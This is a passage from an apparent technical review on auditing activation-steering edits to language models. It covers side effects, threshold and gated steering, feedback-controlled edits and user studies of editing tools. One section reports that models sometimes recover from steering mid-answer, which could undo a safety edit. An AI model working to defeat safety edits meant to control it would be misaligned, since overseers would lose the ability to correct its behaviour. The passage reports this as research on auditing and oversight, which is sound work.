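The average effect was positive for all seven ways of writing the source prompts. But for about a third of the questions, the edit made the wanted answer less likely, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun and colleagues compared output scores directly, so random word choice can't explain the reversals. However, they counted a tiny shift in the wrong direction the same as a large one, and many of the shifts may have been too small to change the answer.

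They could partly predict which vectors would be unreliable. When the activation differences from individual pairs of source examples pointed in similar directions, the vector worked better and moved fewer inputs the wrong way. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between steering success and the gap between positive and negative examples. These results are compatible because the average gap can be large even when the individual differences point in many directions. The author of an edit could calculate how closely the differences align before using the vector, and publish that figure with the edit.

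Suppose an edit is meant to make a model more candid, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 10. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Kind of prompt | Change in score for each prompt | Number in the test | Number per 100 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | +3 | 70 | 30 |
| Requests for feedback on the user's work | −2 | 30 | 70 |
| Average change | | +1.5 | −0.5 |

The author correctly reports an average improvement of 1.5 points on the test. But the model has become less candid on every prompt that asks for feedback on a user's work, and the average would be the same if all 100 prompts had improved by 1.5 points. If most real users ask for feedback, the edit makes the service less candid overall. An auditor can detect this only if the author reports results for each kind of prompt.

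### Loss of quality as the strength increases

Bas and Novak tried steering strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, the target trait usually grew stronger, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then weakened. Coherence and relevance to the question fell steadily from the start and approached zero at high strengths, so increasing the strength until the trait peaks already reduces quality. On average, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted answers. These averages cover all trials, so if they include the highest strengths, they exaggerate the loss at a sensible setting.

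Measuring an edit's side effects at several strengths is more informative when researchers also test random vectors. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) does this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with an edit that affects how much the model relies on supplied text. The measure below is KL divergence, which is zero if the edit leaves the next-word probabilities unchanged and grows as the edited probabilities move further from the originals.

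| Steering strength | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit | 0.019 | 0.076 | 0.117 | 0.170 | 0.303 |
| Matched random vector | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.095 | 0.181 |

At every strength, the random vector disturbed the model more than half as much as the edit did. This means that much of the disturbance would come from any vector of that size, and only the rest depends on the edit's direction. The model's score on questions asked without a text hardly changed up to strength 25, then fell from 0.316 to 0.298 at 30 and 0.282 at 40.

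At strength 20, the edit helped on 10.2% of inputs and hurt on none. MMLU accuracy fell from 0.423 to 0.400 on 1,000 questions, which wasn't statistically significant. But the fall was about the size of its standard error, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a gain of two points to a loss of more than six, and the result doesn't show that the edit is harmless.

### What a side-effect report should contain

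*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 forum post, urged researchers to report performance drops on small versions of standard benchmarks, changes in how well the model predicts good text, and examples where the edit fails. Later evidence supports a longer list.

| Part of the report | What the author should include |
|---|---|
| Target behaviour | The average change, the shares of inputs that improved and got worse, results for each kind of prompt, and the worst failures |
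| Unrelated abilities | Knowledge, reasoning, fluency and relevance, with margins of error |
| Safety behaviours | Refusals of harmful requests, flattery, honesty and bias, with missing or "unknown" answers counted separately |
| Shifted inputs | The same tests with new wording, distracting text and longer conversations |
| Range of strengths | All results below, at and above the strength in use |
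| Random-vector control | The same tests with several random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and token positions |

The control helps the auditor decide what to do about a loss. If random vectors cause the same loss, the edit is probably too strong for that layer. If only the chosen direction causes it, the direction probably overlaps with something else the model needs, and the author may have to build a better one.

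As with circuits, the author should choose the edit's strength using one set of prompts and test it on another. Even if the edit changes nothing, an average of one in 20 separate tests will cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. The simplest remedy is to retest surprising results on new prompts. The report should also give the score on each dataset, because a summary such as entanglement can hide one severe failure among many small changes.

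### What a finite list of tests can't exclude

A side effect may appear only on inputs that the tests don't include. The toy feed-forward unit from earlier outputs zero unless h₁ + h₂ is above 5, and adding the friendly vector v raises that sum by 2. If h₁ + h₂ is 3 or less on every test input, the unit stays off and even a large number of tests will show no effect through it, but the unit will be on for any input where the sum starts above 3. Real models have many such thresholds, and for most of them nobody knows which ordinary prompts would cross them.

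Random sampling allows a more limited claim. If an auditor tests 300 randomly chosen requests and finds no harmful change, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under 1%, a service with a million requests a day would still have nearly 10,000 harmful changes a day. The claim holds only if future requests resemble the sampled ones, and only for harms that the auditor's tests can detect.

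An auditor can at least search for changes that nobody listed in advance. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe an automated method:

1. Group a large bank of prompts by topic, and collect answers from the original and the changed model.
2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from each group, and ask it to describe a difference.
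3. Give that description to a second language model, which must use it to judge which model wrote each of a new set of answers.
4. Keep only the descriptions that pass a statistical test, corrected for the number of descriptions tried.

To check the method, they secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and ran the search on prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one group of prompts revealed the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. So a strong general change can show up even when none of the prompts were written to detect it.

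The other case studies cover changes to a model's weights, not steering, but the method only needs answers from the two models. Its results depend heavily on the prompt bank. With prompts about personality and attitudes, it confirmed 108 of 135 proposed differences after a model was trained on another model's reasoning, but only 41 of 135 after an edit to a model's stored facts. With prompts designed to elicit stereotypes, it confirmed fewer differences for the first change (about 25 of 50) than for the second (37 of 50).

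## Edits that adjust themselves

A constant edit changes the model's activations on every input, including those where the model was already behaving well. An edit that weakens on those inputs should cause fewer side effects. But its author can't say in advance exactly what it will add to the activations, and an auditor has to understand both the vector and the rule that sets the edit's strength.

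How predictable such an edit is depends on what the auditor wants to do:

- replay a past answer, reproducing exactly what the edit did to it
- forecast how the edit will change the answer to a new prompt
- bound the edit, by stating the largest change it could make to an activation on any input

The constant edit h + αv is easy to replay and to bound. For example, the toy edit with v = (1, 1, 0) and α = 2 always shifts an activation by a distance of 2.83. The effects of even a constant edit are harder to forecast, because later layers respond to it differently on different prompts.

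### A switch with a threshold

The simplest adaptive edit is either fully on or fully off. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to refuse some kinds of request and answer the rest. A constant refusal vector couldn't do this. In their example, it made a small Qwen model refuse even to name two countries that use the euro.

Their method, known as CAST, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, in this case for refusal. The condition vector c comes from contrasting the prompts they want to detect with other prompts, such as harmful requests with harmless ones. The edit adds v only if the activation is similar enough to c:

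h′ = h + αv if |h·c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖) > θ

h′ = h otherwise

Here θ is the threshold. Lee and colleagues write the similarity as the cosine between h and its projection onto c, which simplifies to this expression. In practice they also compress the projection with a tanh function. The check can happen at an early layer and the edit at later ones. Once an input meets the condition, the edit stays on for the rest of the answer. A grid search finds the layer, threshold and comparison direction (> or <) that best separate the training prompts.

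They tested the rule on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they hadn't used to build it. In Hermes 2 Pro, it raised the refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. The other models showed a similar pattern.

A small error rate on harmless prompts can still matter if harmful ones are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the edit would cause about 64 more refusals of harmful requests and about 1,400 more refusals of harmless ones. The second figure is rough, because the increase from 1.0% to 2.4% came from only seven prompts in the test. An auditor still needs to know how common the condition will be in real use.

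The rule is also easy to misread. In Hermes 2 Pro, the search produced a rule that triggers a refusal when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. The model refuses when its activation is almost at right angles to the "harmful" vector, so an auditor who assumed that high similarity meant harm would read the rule backwards. One likely reason for the unexpected direction is that the team subtracted the average activation before extracting c but not before applying the rule. Changing one character in the code, from < to >, would reverse the policy and make the edit act on exactly the inputs it now leaves alone.

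### Two prompts on either side of a threshold

The toy model shows what a threshold does to similar inputs. Suppose an engineer wants answers about the weather to be friendlier. The condition vector is the "weather" direction (0, 0, 1), the threshold is 0.5, and the edit adds 2v. For simplicity, the check and the edit use the same activation. The two prompts are "The weather in Lisbon today is" and "The weather in Lisbon now is".

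| | "today" | "now" |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (3, 1, 1.80) | (3, 1, 1.85) |
| Similarity to "weather" | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| Edit | None | Add 2v |
| Resulting vector | (3, 1, 1.80) | (5, 3, 1.85) |
| Score of "lovely" | 3 | 5 |
| Score of "awful" | 0.8 | −1.15 |
| Score of "cloudy" | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Chosen word | cloudy | lovely |

Without the edit, the model would choose "cloudy" for both prompts. With the edit, a difference of 0.05 in one number changes the answer, and a user who reworded the question would get a different forecast. An auditor who has the activation and the rule can fully explain both answers, but someone who has read only the prompts would have no reason to expect different answers.

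The jump can be even larger. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) uses a condition vector to detect whether the model is processing a valid or an invalid argument, then subtracts the steering vector if the argument is valid and adds it if it is invalid. One version of this rule improved the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Llama model by up to 15%. But two inputs on either side of the boundary now get opposite edits, which differ by 2αv instead of αv.

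These boundaries are least reliable between similar kinds of prompts. Lee and colleagues found that restricting a model to one topic worked better when that topic was very different from the others. For instance, hate speech was easier to separate from other topics than legal questions were.

### A strength for every token

A smoother rule can avoid the jump. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describe a method called DSAS, first released in December 2025. It multiplies the edit by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that it computes separately for every token and every edited layer:

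h′ = h + g(h)λv

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

λ is the overall strength, and w and b are learned weights. In the general form, h′ = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h), T can be any existing edit.

In the toy model, let w be (0, 0, 4), b be −7.3 and λ be 2. The gate is 0.475 for the "today" prompt and 0.525 for the "now" prompt, so the edit adds 0.95v and 1.05v, and the model chooses "lovely" for both. For an activation with a small weather component, such as (3, 1, 0.5), the gate is 0.005 and the edit adds almost nothing. The chosen word still has to change at some point between very different prompts, but the edit no longer introduces an additional jump.

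To make models less toxic, the team trained each layer's gate on 32 toxic and 32 ordinary sentences. They then compared methods on separate prompts designed to provoke toxic text. They ran each method at the strength that gave the lowest toxicity without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%.

| Toxicity of answers | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
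|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Contrastive activation addition with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

So the gate allowed a larger reduction in toxicity within the same limits on damage. CAST did poorly on Gemma because its switch seldom turned on. Its detectors had F1 scores of only 70 to 73% across the three models, and a detector that flagged everything would score 67% if half the examples were toxic. The search also produced a different rule for each model. The edit switched on below 0.049 in the smaller Qwen model and below 0.006 in Gemma, but above 0.024 in the larger Qwen model. An auditor therefore can't assume that a rule checked in one model will be the same in another.

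In a second experiment, a gate kept an edit from disrupting the response to an unrelated prompt. The researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the start of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With the constant edit, the model continued with text about creating an instance of a "User" class. With the gate, it went on telling a story about an old man, although λ was twice as high. When the prompt was about bananas, the gated model stopped mentioning them but drifted into a confused passage about numbers and a text file.

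### What the gate adds to the audit

The gate values show which tokens the edit changed and by how much. A constant edit can't provide this record because it treats every token alike. For a 500-token answer from a model with 28 edited layers, the record has 14,000 numbers, which an auditor can average over layers and display as colours on the text. *GAPS* (2026) gives each number in an activation its own gate. For the same answer, the record for just one layer with 4,096 numbers would have about two million entries, making it more precise but much harder to read.

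An auditor still has to check whether the gate responds to the right thing. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested their gate on 600 comments, half of them toxic, and it classified 76 to 80% correctly. Its values were also well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of comments with a value near 0.7, for example, were toxic. But they measured this on averages over whole comments, whereas the edit uses the gate on single tokens.

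A more direct test used 2,000 online comments in which people had marked the toxic words. Within the toxic comments, a marked token got a higher gate value than an unmarked one 70 to 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The gate value therefore tends to be higher on toxic words, but an auditor can't assume that a highlighted token is toxic.

Gates can also fail without warning. When the researchers added so much noise to the training activations that the gate could learn nothing useful, its value settled near 0.5 for every token, which turned the method into a constant edit at half strength. They call this a safe fallback because it performs no worse than the constant edit it replaces. But an operator who chose the gate to protect ordinary prompts would lose that protection. If λ were 2, every token would get the full constant edit.

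### Feedback fixed in advance

Engineers often correct a system with a feedback controller, which measures how far the system is from a target and uses this error to set the next correction. The standard type combines three terms. The proportional term depends on the current error. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing if the system settles short of the target. The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing and reduces overshoot.

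Nguyen and colleagues build steering vectors in this way and call the method PID Steering. Their formula is

u(k) = Kp r(k) + Ki (r(0) + … + r(k − 1)) + Kd (r(k) − r(k − 1))

where Kp, Ki and Kd set the size of each term. The formula looks like a controller that reacts while the model answers, but k counts layers, not tokens or moments in time. The error r(k) is the difference at layer k between the mean activations on two sets of training prompts. In their main version, they add the correction for each layer to the unwanted training prompts before measuring the error at the next. The feedback therefore happens while they build the edit.

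Suppose that, along one direction, the errors at three successive layers are 4, 3 and 2, and that the gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The correction at the third layer is 2 + 0.1 × (4 + 3) + 0.05 × (2 − 3) = 2.65. It is the same whatever the user asks, because all three terms are fixed before deployment. An auditor can therefore treat it as a constant edit with a different vector at each layer. To replay an answer, they need only the finished vectors and how the code applies them, not the training prompts or the gains.

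However, Nguyen and colleagues also describe using their vectors to remove a direction, and the size of that kind of edit depends on the activation.

The method cut the share of toxic answers from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama 3 8B. The best method that used only a proportional term reached 0.68% and 1.21%, although the reported margins of error overlap. The team also proves that, under certain conditions, the controller keeps the error stable and removes part of any lasting offset. But the proof concerns the average error over pairs of training prompts, so it doesn't guarantee the result for a particular user's prompt.

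### Feedback while the model runs

Other controllers do measure the error during use. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered a model that turns camera images and written instructions into the movements of a robot arm. To make the arm move higher, they set a target of twice its starting height. At each time step t, they measured the error e(t), the target minus the current height, and computed

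α(t) = Kp e(t) + Ki (e(0) + … + e(t)) + Kd (e(t) − e(t − 1))

α(t) is limited to between 0 and 20 and sets the values of ten neurons whose output favours words such as "up" and "forward". The formula is almost the same as PID Steering's, but here every term depends on what the robot has just done.

Adjusting the edit helped because a push that is suitable at one moment can be harmful at the next. When the task was to put a mug in a microwave, a constant edit raised the arm so far that it hit the top of the microwave. Strong constant edits reduced task success to as little as 1.8%, while the controller kept it close to the unedited model's 71.4%. A controller trained by reinforcement learning did a little better, with success rates of 73.9% when steering height and 76.1% when steering speed. But that controller is itself a learned model, so an auditor can't read its behaviour from three gains,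 as they can with the first controller.

Language models can have live feedback too. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes a method that computes its gains beforehand, then measures at each layer how far the current activation is from a target value for some feature. In a toy version, the feature is friendliness and the target for h·v is 8. The activation (3, 1, 2) has a product of 4, so the edit adds 2v, while (4, 3, 0) has a product of 7 and needs only 0.5v. For (6, 4, 0), with a product of 10, the edit subtracts v and makes the text less friendly, which an auditor who knew only that this was a "friendliness" edit wouldn't expect.

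### What each rule preserves

To replay any of these edits, an auditor needs the exact model, the full text of the prompt (including any system prompt) and the text of the answer. The table lists what else they need. The bounds assume that every rule except the robot's adds a vector to an activation.

| Rule | Also store for replay | Also estimate for a forecast | Bound on the change at one position and layer |
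|---|---|---|---|
| Constant edit | Vector, strength, layers and token positions | The model's response to the edit | α‖v‖ |
| Threshold | The same, plus the condition vector, threshold, layer checked and direction of comparison | Whether the input will cross the threshold | α‖v‖ |
| Gate for each token | The same as for a constant edit, plus the gate's weights at every layer | Gate values on text the model hasn't written yet | λ‖v‖ |
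| PID Steering | The finished vector for each layer and its strength | The model's response to the edit | α‖u(k)‖ |
| Live controller on a robot | Gains, target, limits, images and every measurement | How the robot and its surroundings will behave | Limits on the ten neurons' values |

An adaptive edit can still be easy to replay. Running the saved text through the same model with the same edit should reproduce the activations and gate values, unless the rule uses information that isn't in the text. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), for example, chooses at random which tokens to steer. It reports that steering a fraction of the tokens gives most of the effect of steering all of them, with a better trade-off between control and fluency. To replay such an answer, an auditor also needs the random choices or the seed that generated them.

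Rounding is another problem, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. A similarity of 0.5000001 on one machine could become 0.4999999 on another, which would switch the whole edit off if the threshold is 0.5. Logging the decision or gate value when the model answers is safer than relying on recomputing it. For CAST, this requires one yes-or-no entry per condition.

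An adaptive rule complicates prediction more than any other part of an audit. If the edit depends on a threshold, the auditor has to predict the detector's decision as well as the model's response. If a gate is set for each token, the edit can change a word, which changes the next activation, which then sets the next gate. In DSAS, each layer's gate also depends on an activation that edits at earlier layers have changed. An auditor can estimate average behaviour by testing, but predicting one answer in detail usually means running the model.

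Bounds on an edit's size hold up better when the edit adjusts itself, and would be especially useful to a regulator who has to approve an edit before seeing the inputs. But a bound can be higher than it appears. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that DSAS works best with λ above 1, and for one type of edit in Gemma they estimated a suitable value of 2.84. At that value, the largest possible change is nearly three times that of a constant edit with λ at 1, even though the gate reduces the edit on most tokens. In another version, they replaced the gate's S-shaped function with ReLU, which has no upper limit, so the edit is unbounded unless someone adds a cap.

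*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) fixes the total amount of steering and uses a gate only to choose when to apply it. This could give the auditor a limit for the whole answer as well as for each token. But even a tight limit on activations doesn't limit what the model writes, because a small change to an early word can change the rest of the answer.

A selective edit is therefore easiest to justify when few inputs need correction and a constant edit would noticeably harm the model's output on the rest. A constant edit may be better when its side effects are small, or when nobody can measure the detector's errors on the inputs the system will receive. A compromise would be a simple rule that caps the edit's strength and logs each decision, even if a more elaborate rule scored slightly better.

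### Models that recover partway through an answer

An auditor who knows the edit at every token still can't assume that its effect lasts for the whole answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that a model sometimes breaks off, writes that it has made a mistake and returns to the question while the edit is still active.

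Researchers asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while adding a sparse-autoencoder feature unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards human body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then said it had made a mistake and started again. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, though the second still included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law from optics.

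Such successful restarts occurred in 3.8% of the large Llama model's 4,877 steered answers, and in fewer than 1% for each of the four smaller models. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Vectors built from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of 3.6% in the large model, so the effect isn't limited to autoencoder features. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so the study would have missed answers that drifted back to the subject without one.

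The model may restart because it reads its own off-topic text, which is a simpler explanation than sensing the edit inside itself. In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginning of an off-topic answer into a fresh run with no steering. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% in the matched steered runs, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Reading its own off-topic text is therefore enough to make the model restart, and the edit seems to make this less likely.

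The recovery after a restart is harder to explain. The team scored the relevance of the text the model wrote while steering continued. The score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after a passage of on-topic text, and 54.5 for the model's own text after a restart. They conclude that on-topic context explains only about half of the recovery. This may overstate the part that context doesn't explain, because they took the post-restart text only from episodes in which the model had recovered and didn't select the comparison text this way. They have some evidence that internal features contribute. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features didn't reduce them.

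For an auditor's forecasts, how much the restart rate varies matters more than the overall rate. Restarts were most common at intermediate strengths, since weak edits didn't push the model off the subject and strong ones left it unable to write coherently. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic raised the share of answers with a successful restart from 3.8% to 14.8%. So a developer who adds an ordinary-looking sentence to the system prompt can change how long an edit's effect lasts without changing the edit. A test that looks only at the first few sentences of each answer would miss the recovery.

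The same behaviour could protect a model against an attacker's edit or undo a safety edit, and McKenzie and colleagues say the model cannot tell these apart. They tested only vectors for irrelevant subjects, so we don't know whether models recover from vectors for honesty or refusal. They also kept the edit's strength constant within each answer. A live controller might treat the model's recovery as a new error and strengthen the edit, and its integral term would keep strengthening it for as long as the model counteracted it.

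## What people understand when they use editing tools

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests on models, and few researchers have tested whether people can understand an edit. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier user studies of steering and knew of only two. Their own study is the closest to an audit, because participants had to find a fault in a model and correct it with an edit.

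### Eight practitioners and two faults

Labarta and colleagues interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never used steering. The model was CLIP, which scores how well an image matches text and can classify an image by comparing it with a list of labels. In the first task, words written on an image overrode what the image showed. For example, CLIP labelled a banana "zebra" with 72% confidence. In the second, replacing a man with a woman moved the predicted job towards a lower-status one, such as from doctor to nurse.

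The participants used a web tool that splits CLIP's representation of an image into sparse-autoencoder features, which the study calls components. It ranks the components by their influence on the prediction and gives each one a short description and some example images. In the first phase of each task, participants could only inspect these explanations. Once they had started to form a theory about the fault, or had stopped making progress, the researchers switched on the editing controls. Each component then had a slider m, running from −1 to 1, which changed the component's amount a to

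a′ = a(1 + m)

Setting the slider to −1 removes the component, 0 leaves it alone, and 1 doubles it.

| | Words on the image | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible component | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

All eight people corrected both faults, but in three of the 16 cases the person hadn't identified the responsible component. In one of those three, the person hadn't even recognised that the written words were the problem, and found a correction on the fourth attempt.

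Only one participant understood that the slider multiplied the amount already present. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, one thought it fine-tuned the model, and another described it as a contrast. The participant who understood it was also the one who corrected the gender bias without finding the component behind it, so a user can know exactly what a control does without knowing what is wrong with the model.

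These misunderstandings would lead to wrong predictions. In one of the study's examples, the "woman" component had an amount of 3.3, so moving the slider to 1 would double it to 6.6. If the amount in an image is 0, it stays at 0 at every slider setting. Someone who thinks the slider adds a concept would expect to be able to make the concept appear in that image. Someone who thinks it fine-tunes the model would expect the correction to remain after the session.

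### Why a correct result didn't require understanding

The tool showed the true label and allowed unlimited attempts, so people could succeed by trial and error. Suppose removing any one of three components in the top ten would restore the true label. Someone who tried the ten in random order would need (10 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 2.75 attempts on average, without knowing what any of them represented. The participants needed fewer attempts than that, but the ranking also helped them by listing the components most likely to be responsible first.

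Different edits can correct the model's label for the same image. Seven participants removed suspicious components, which tests whether the wrong answer depends on them. Two increased the components for the right answer. One of them first reduced the components that respond to text and then increased those for bananas, until "zebra" fell to 11% and "banana" reached 80%. Increasing the banana components alone could restore the right label, but it would leave the model just as sensitive to written words, so a lemon with "zebra" written on it could still get the wrong label.

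To understand a correction, a person also has to know what it would do on other images. Removing the "woman" component may change "nurse" to "doctor" on a picture of a female doctor, but it might do the same on a picture of a female nurse. The participants checked each correction only on the image in front of them, so they couldn't see whether it caused errors on others.

The sliders changed what people based their trust on. In the first phase, two of the eight participants strongly trusted the explanations because they found the explanations plausible. After using the sliders, six based their trust on how the model responded. The model's response is better evidence than plausibility, but it shows only that the component affects that one prediction.

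One participant called a successful correction "a proof for the hypothesis", but most were more careful. Five mentioned limits to their claims about causes without being asked, three worried that changing one component would disturb others, and three pointed out that correcting single cases doesn't show that a correction generalises. One suggested that the tool should display a global score, so that users could weigh a local correction against any harm it did elsewhere.

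The study had only eight participants, so these counts are a rough guide to how practitioners behave. Everyone used the explanations before the sliders and did the text task before the gender task, so practice may explain some of the change in trust and why people made fewer attempts on the second task. Because everyone succeeded, the study can't show how much the tool helped. A careful person could have guessed both faults by looking at the images, and one participant asked for a problem they couldn't have solved unaided. The results may also not carry over to language models, because an image classifier's label is either right or wrong, whereas an edit to a chatbot can change many properties of an answer at once.

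### Noticing, liking and getting what one wants

The largest user study of steering tested whether readers notice its effects. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35, producing 48 texts for each of 19 prompts. A separate group of ten people read the texts for each prompt, making 190 participants. They rated how strongly each text expressed each emotion, and how comprehensible it was, on scales from 0 to 7.

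Between no steering and the highest strength, the average rating for disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86 and the rating for fear from 0.85 to 4.80. Joy, anger and sadness rose less, and surprise didn't rise. Comprehensibility began to fall at strengths of about 0.15 to 0.2 for most emotions.

The side effects are more interesting to an auditor. Readers found that text steered towards anger also expressed more disgust and sadness. An automatic classifier mostly gave the other emotions steady or falling scores, so anyone relying on it would have reported fewer side effects than people noticed. Diallo and colleagues still suggest that automatic scores can replace human ones, partly because the two rose together as the steering strength increased, with an average correlation of 0.776. But they measured that correlation only for the emotion the edit was meant to produce.

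Individual readers also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, a single reader's reliability was 0.24 to 0.43 for the five emotions that responded to steering, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for the average of ten readers. A single auditor reading edited answers may therefore misjudge their tone. The readers in this study didn't see the vectors and weren't asked to predict what an edit would do.

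The other study that Labarta and colleagues knew of measured usability. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a tool for searching through autoencoder features, inspecting them, and raising or lowering them to see how the output changes. Twelve computer-science students spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a topic of their choice. On average, they rated the steering view 4.58 out of 5 for letting them observe a feature's effect on the output, and the tool the same for ease of use.

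A user can sincerely agree that a tool reveals a feature's effect and still misjudge that effect. In one of the paper's demonstrations, an expert examined a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics" and found that it also responded strongly to "plant" meaning a factory. A high usability score doesn't measure how many of the students would have noticed this second meaning.

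*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people got answers that suited them. The 14 participants asked a chatbot for help with everyday plans, such as choosing a gift. The researchers could steer the chatbot between "budget" and "luxury" or along similar dimensions. Each person tried four versions. One responded only to prompts, one had a slider, one set the steering strength beforehand by asking the user to choose between pairs of answers, and one adjusted it in the background based on the user's messages.

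The participants had rated their preferences in advance, and answers from the steered versions matched these ratings better than answers from prompting alone. The correlation was 0.46 with the slider and 0.59 with the calibrated version, compared with 0.11 for prompting. Ratings of satisfaction and perceived control didn't differ significantly between any steered version and prompting.

The calibrated version's answers matched people's preferences best, yet its steering strength had almost no relation to what the answers expressed (a correlation of 0.04). For one participant, the calibration produced a strong preference for cheap gifts. They disliked the result and repeatedly asked for more expensive options, including "reputable or designer options". Bo and colleagues conclude that prompting lets users keep control when the steering is wrong. Prompting can also make a good match misleading,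 because a user could be happy with an answer they got in spite of the edit.

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, October 2026) comes closer to measuring understanding. It presents a writing tool that samples 30 answers to a prompt, finds the main directions in which their activations vary, and turns up to three of these into sliders. A language model names each slider by comparing texts from its two ends, giving labels such as "Formality", "Urgency" and "Dissonance". After using the tool, 16 participants rated the statement "When I made an adjustment, the text changed in the way I expected" on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody chose less than 4, and the median was 5. The median rating for the labels' accuracy was also 5, but participants were less convinced that the sliders changed only what the labels described.

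People gave these ratings after seeing the result, so the ratings depend on their memory of what they had expected. Mallavarapu and Gu asked participants to write down what they wanted to change before they saw the sliders, but someone who wants a more formal message hasn't predicted what the "Formality" slider will do to it. The tool also showed sample text from both ends of each slider for the prompt the person was working on. People may therefore have based their expectations on the samples rather than the label, and might have done worse on a new prompt.

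### When confidence rises and accuracy barely does

Research on explanations uses a more direct measure called simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of that input.

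Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a counterfactual test with 28 volunteers, without editing the model. The volunteers read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question. They predicted again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

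Hong and Roth describe the gain in accuracy as modest. It is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and may well come from chance or from thinking about the same question twice. The rise in confidence is much larger and harder to justify. The volunteers' written reasons show one way unjustified confidence can arise. Some dropped a correct prediction because the explanation contained a plausible detail that was irrelevant to GPT-4's next answer.

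An editing tool could easily make its users more confident without making them better at predicting the model's behavior, especially if it shows them the edit working a few times. Such users are more likely to approve a bad edit.

The same study suggests that language models are poor substitutes for the volunteers. Explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one, although part of the gain may come from the models abstaining less often. On questions people also answered, the language model's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also warns that language models can bypass the explanation when predicting. A description that helps a model predict an edit's effects may therefore do little to help a human auditor.

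### An experiment that would test understanding

No published study appears to have asked people to predict how an edit will change a model's responses to inputs they haven't seen. A direct test could use a dozen edits to one chatbot, so that the result doesn't depend on any single edit, and randomly assign people to four groups.

| Group | What participants study before predicting |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The edit's name, description and strength, and the rule for when it acts |
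| Examples | Ten pairs of answers, with and without the edit |
| Both | The explanation and the ten pairs |
| Neither | Only the fact that somebody has edited the model |

Every group except the last gets the same amount of time to study its material. As in the earlier test of written descriptions, participants then see the unedited model's answers to new prompts and predict how the edit will change them. They give separate probabilities that the edit will change the target behaviour and several others, such as accuracy, length, refusals and willingness to correct the user. The researchers run the model many times with and without the edit, and readers who don't know which answers came from the edited model judge what changed. Each prediction's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the change happened and 0 if it didn't.

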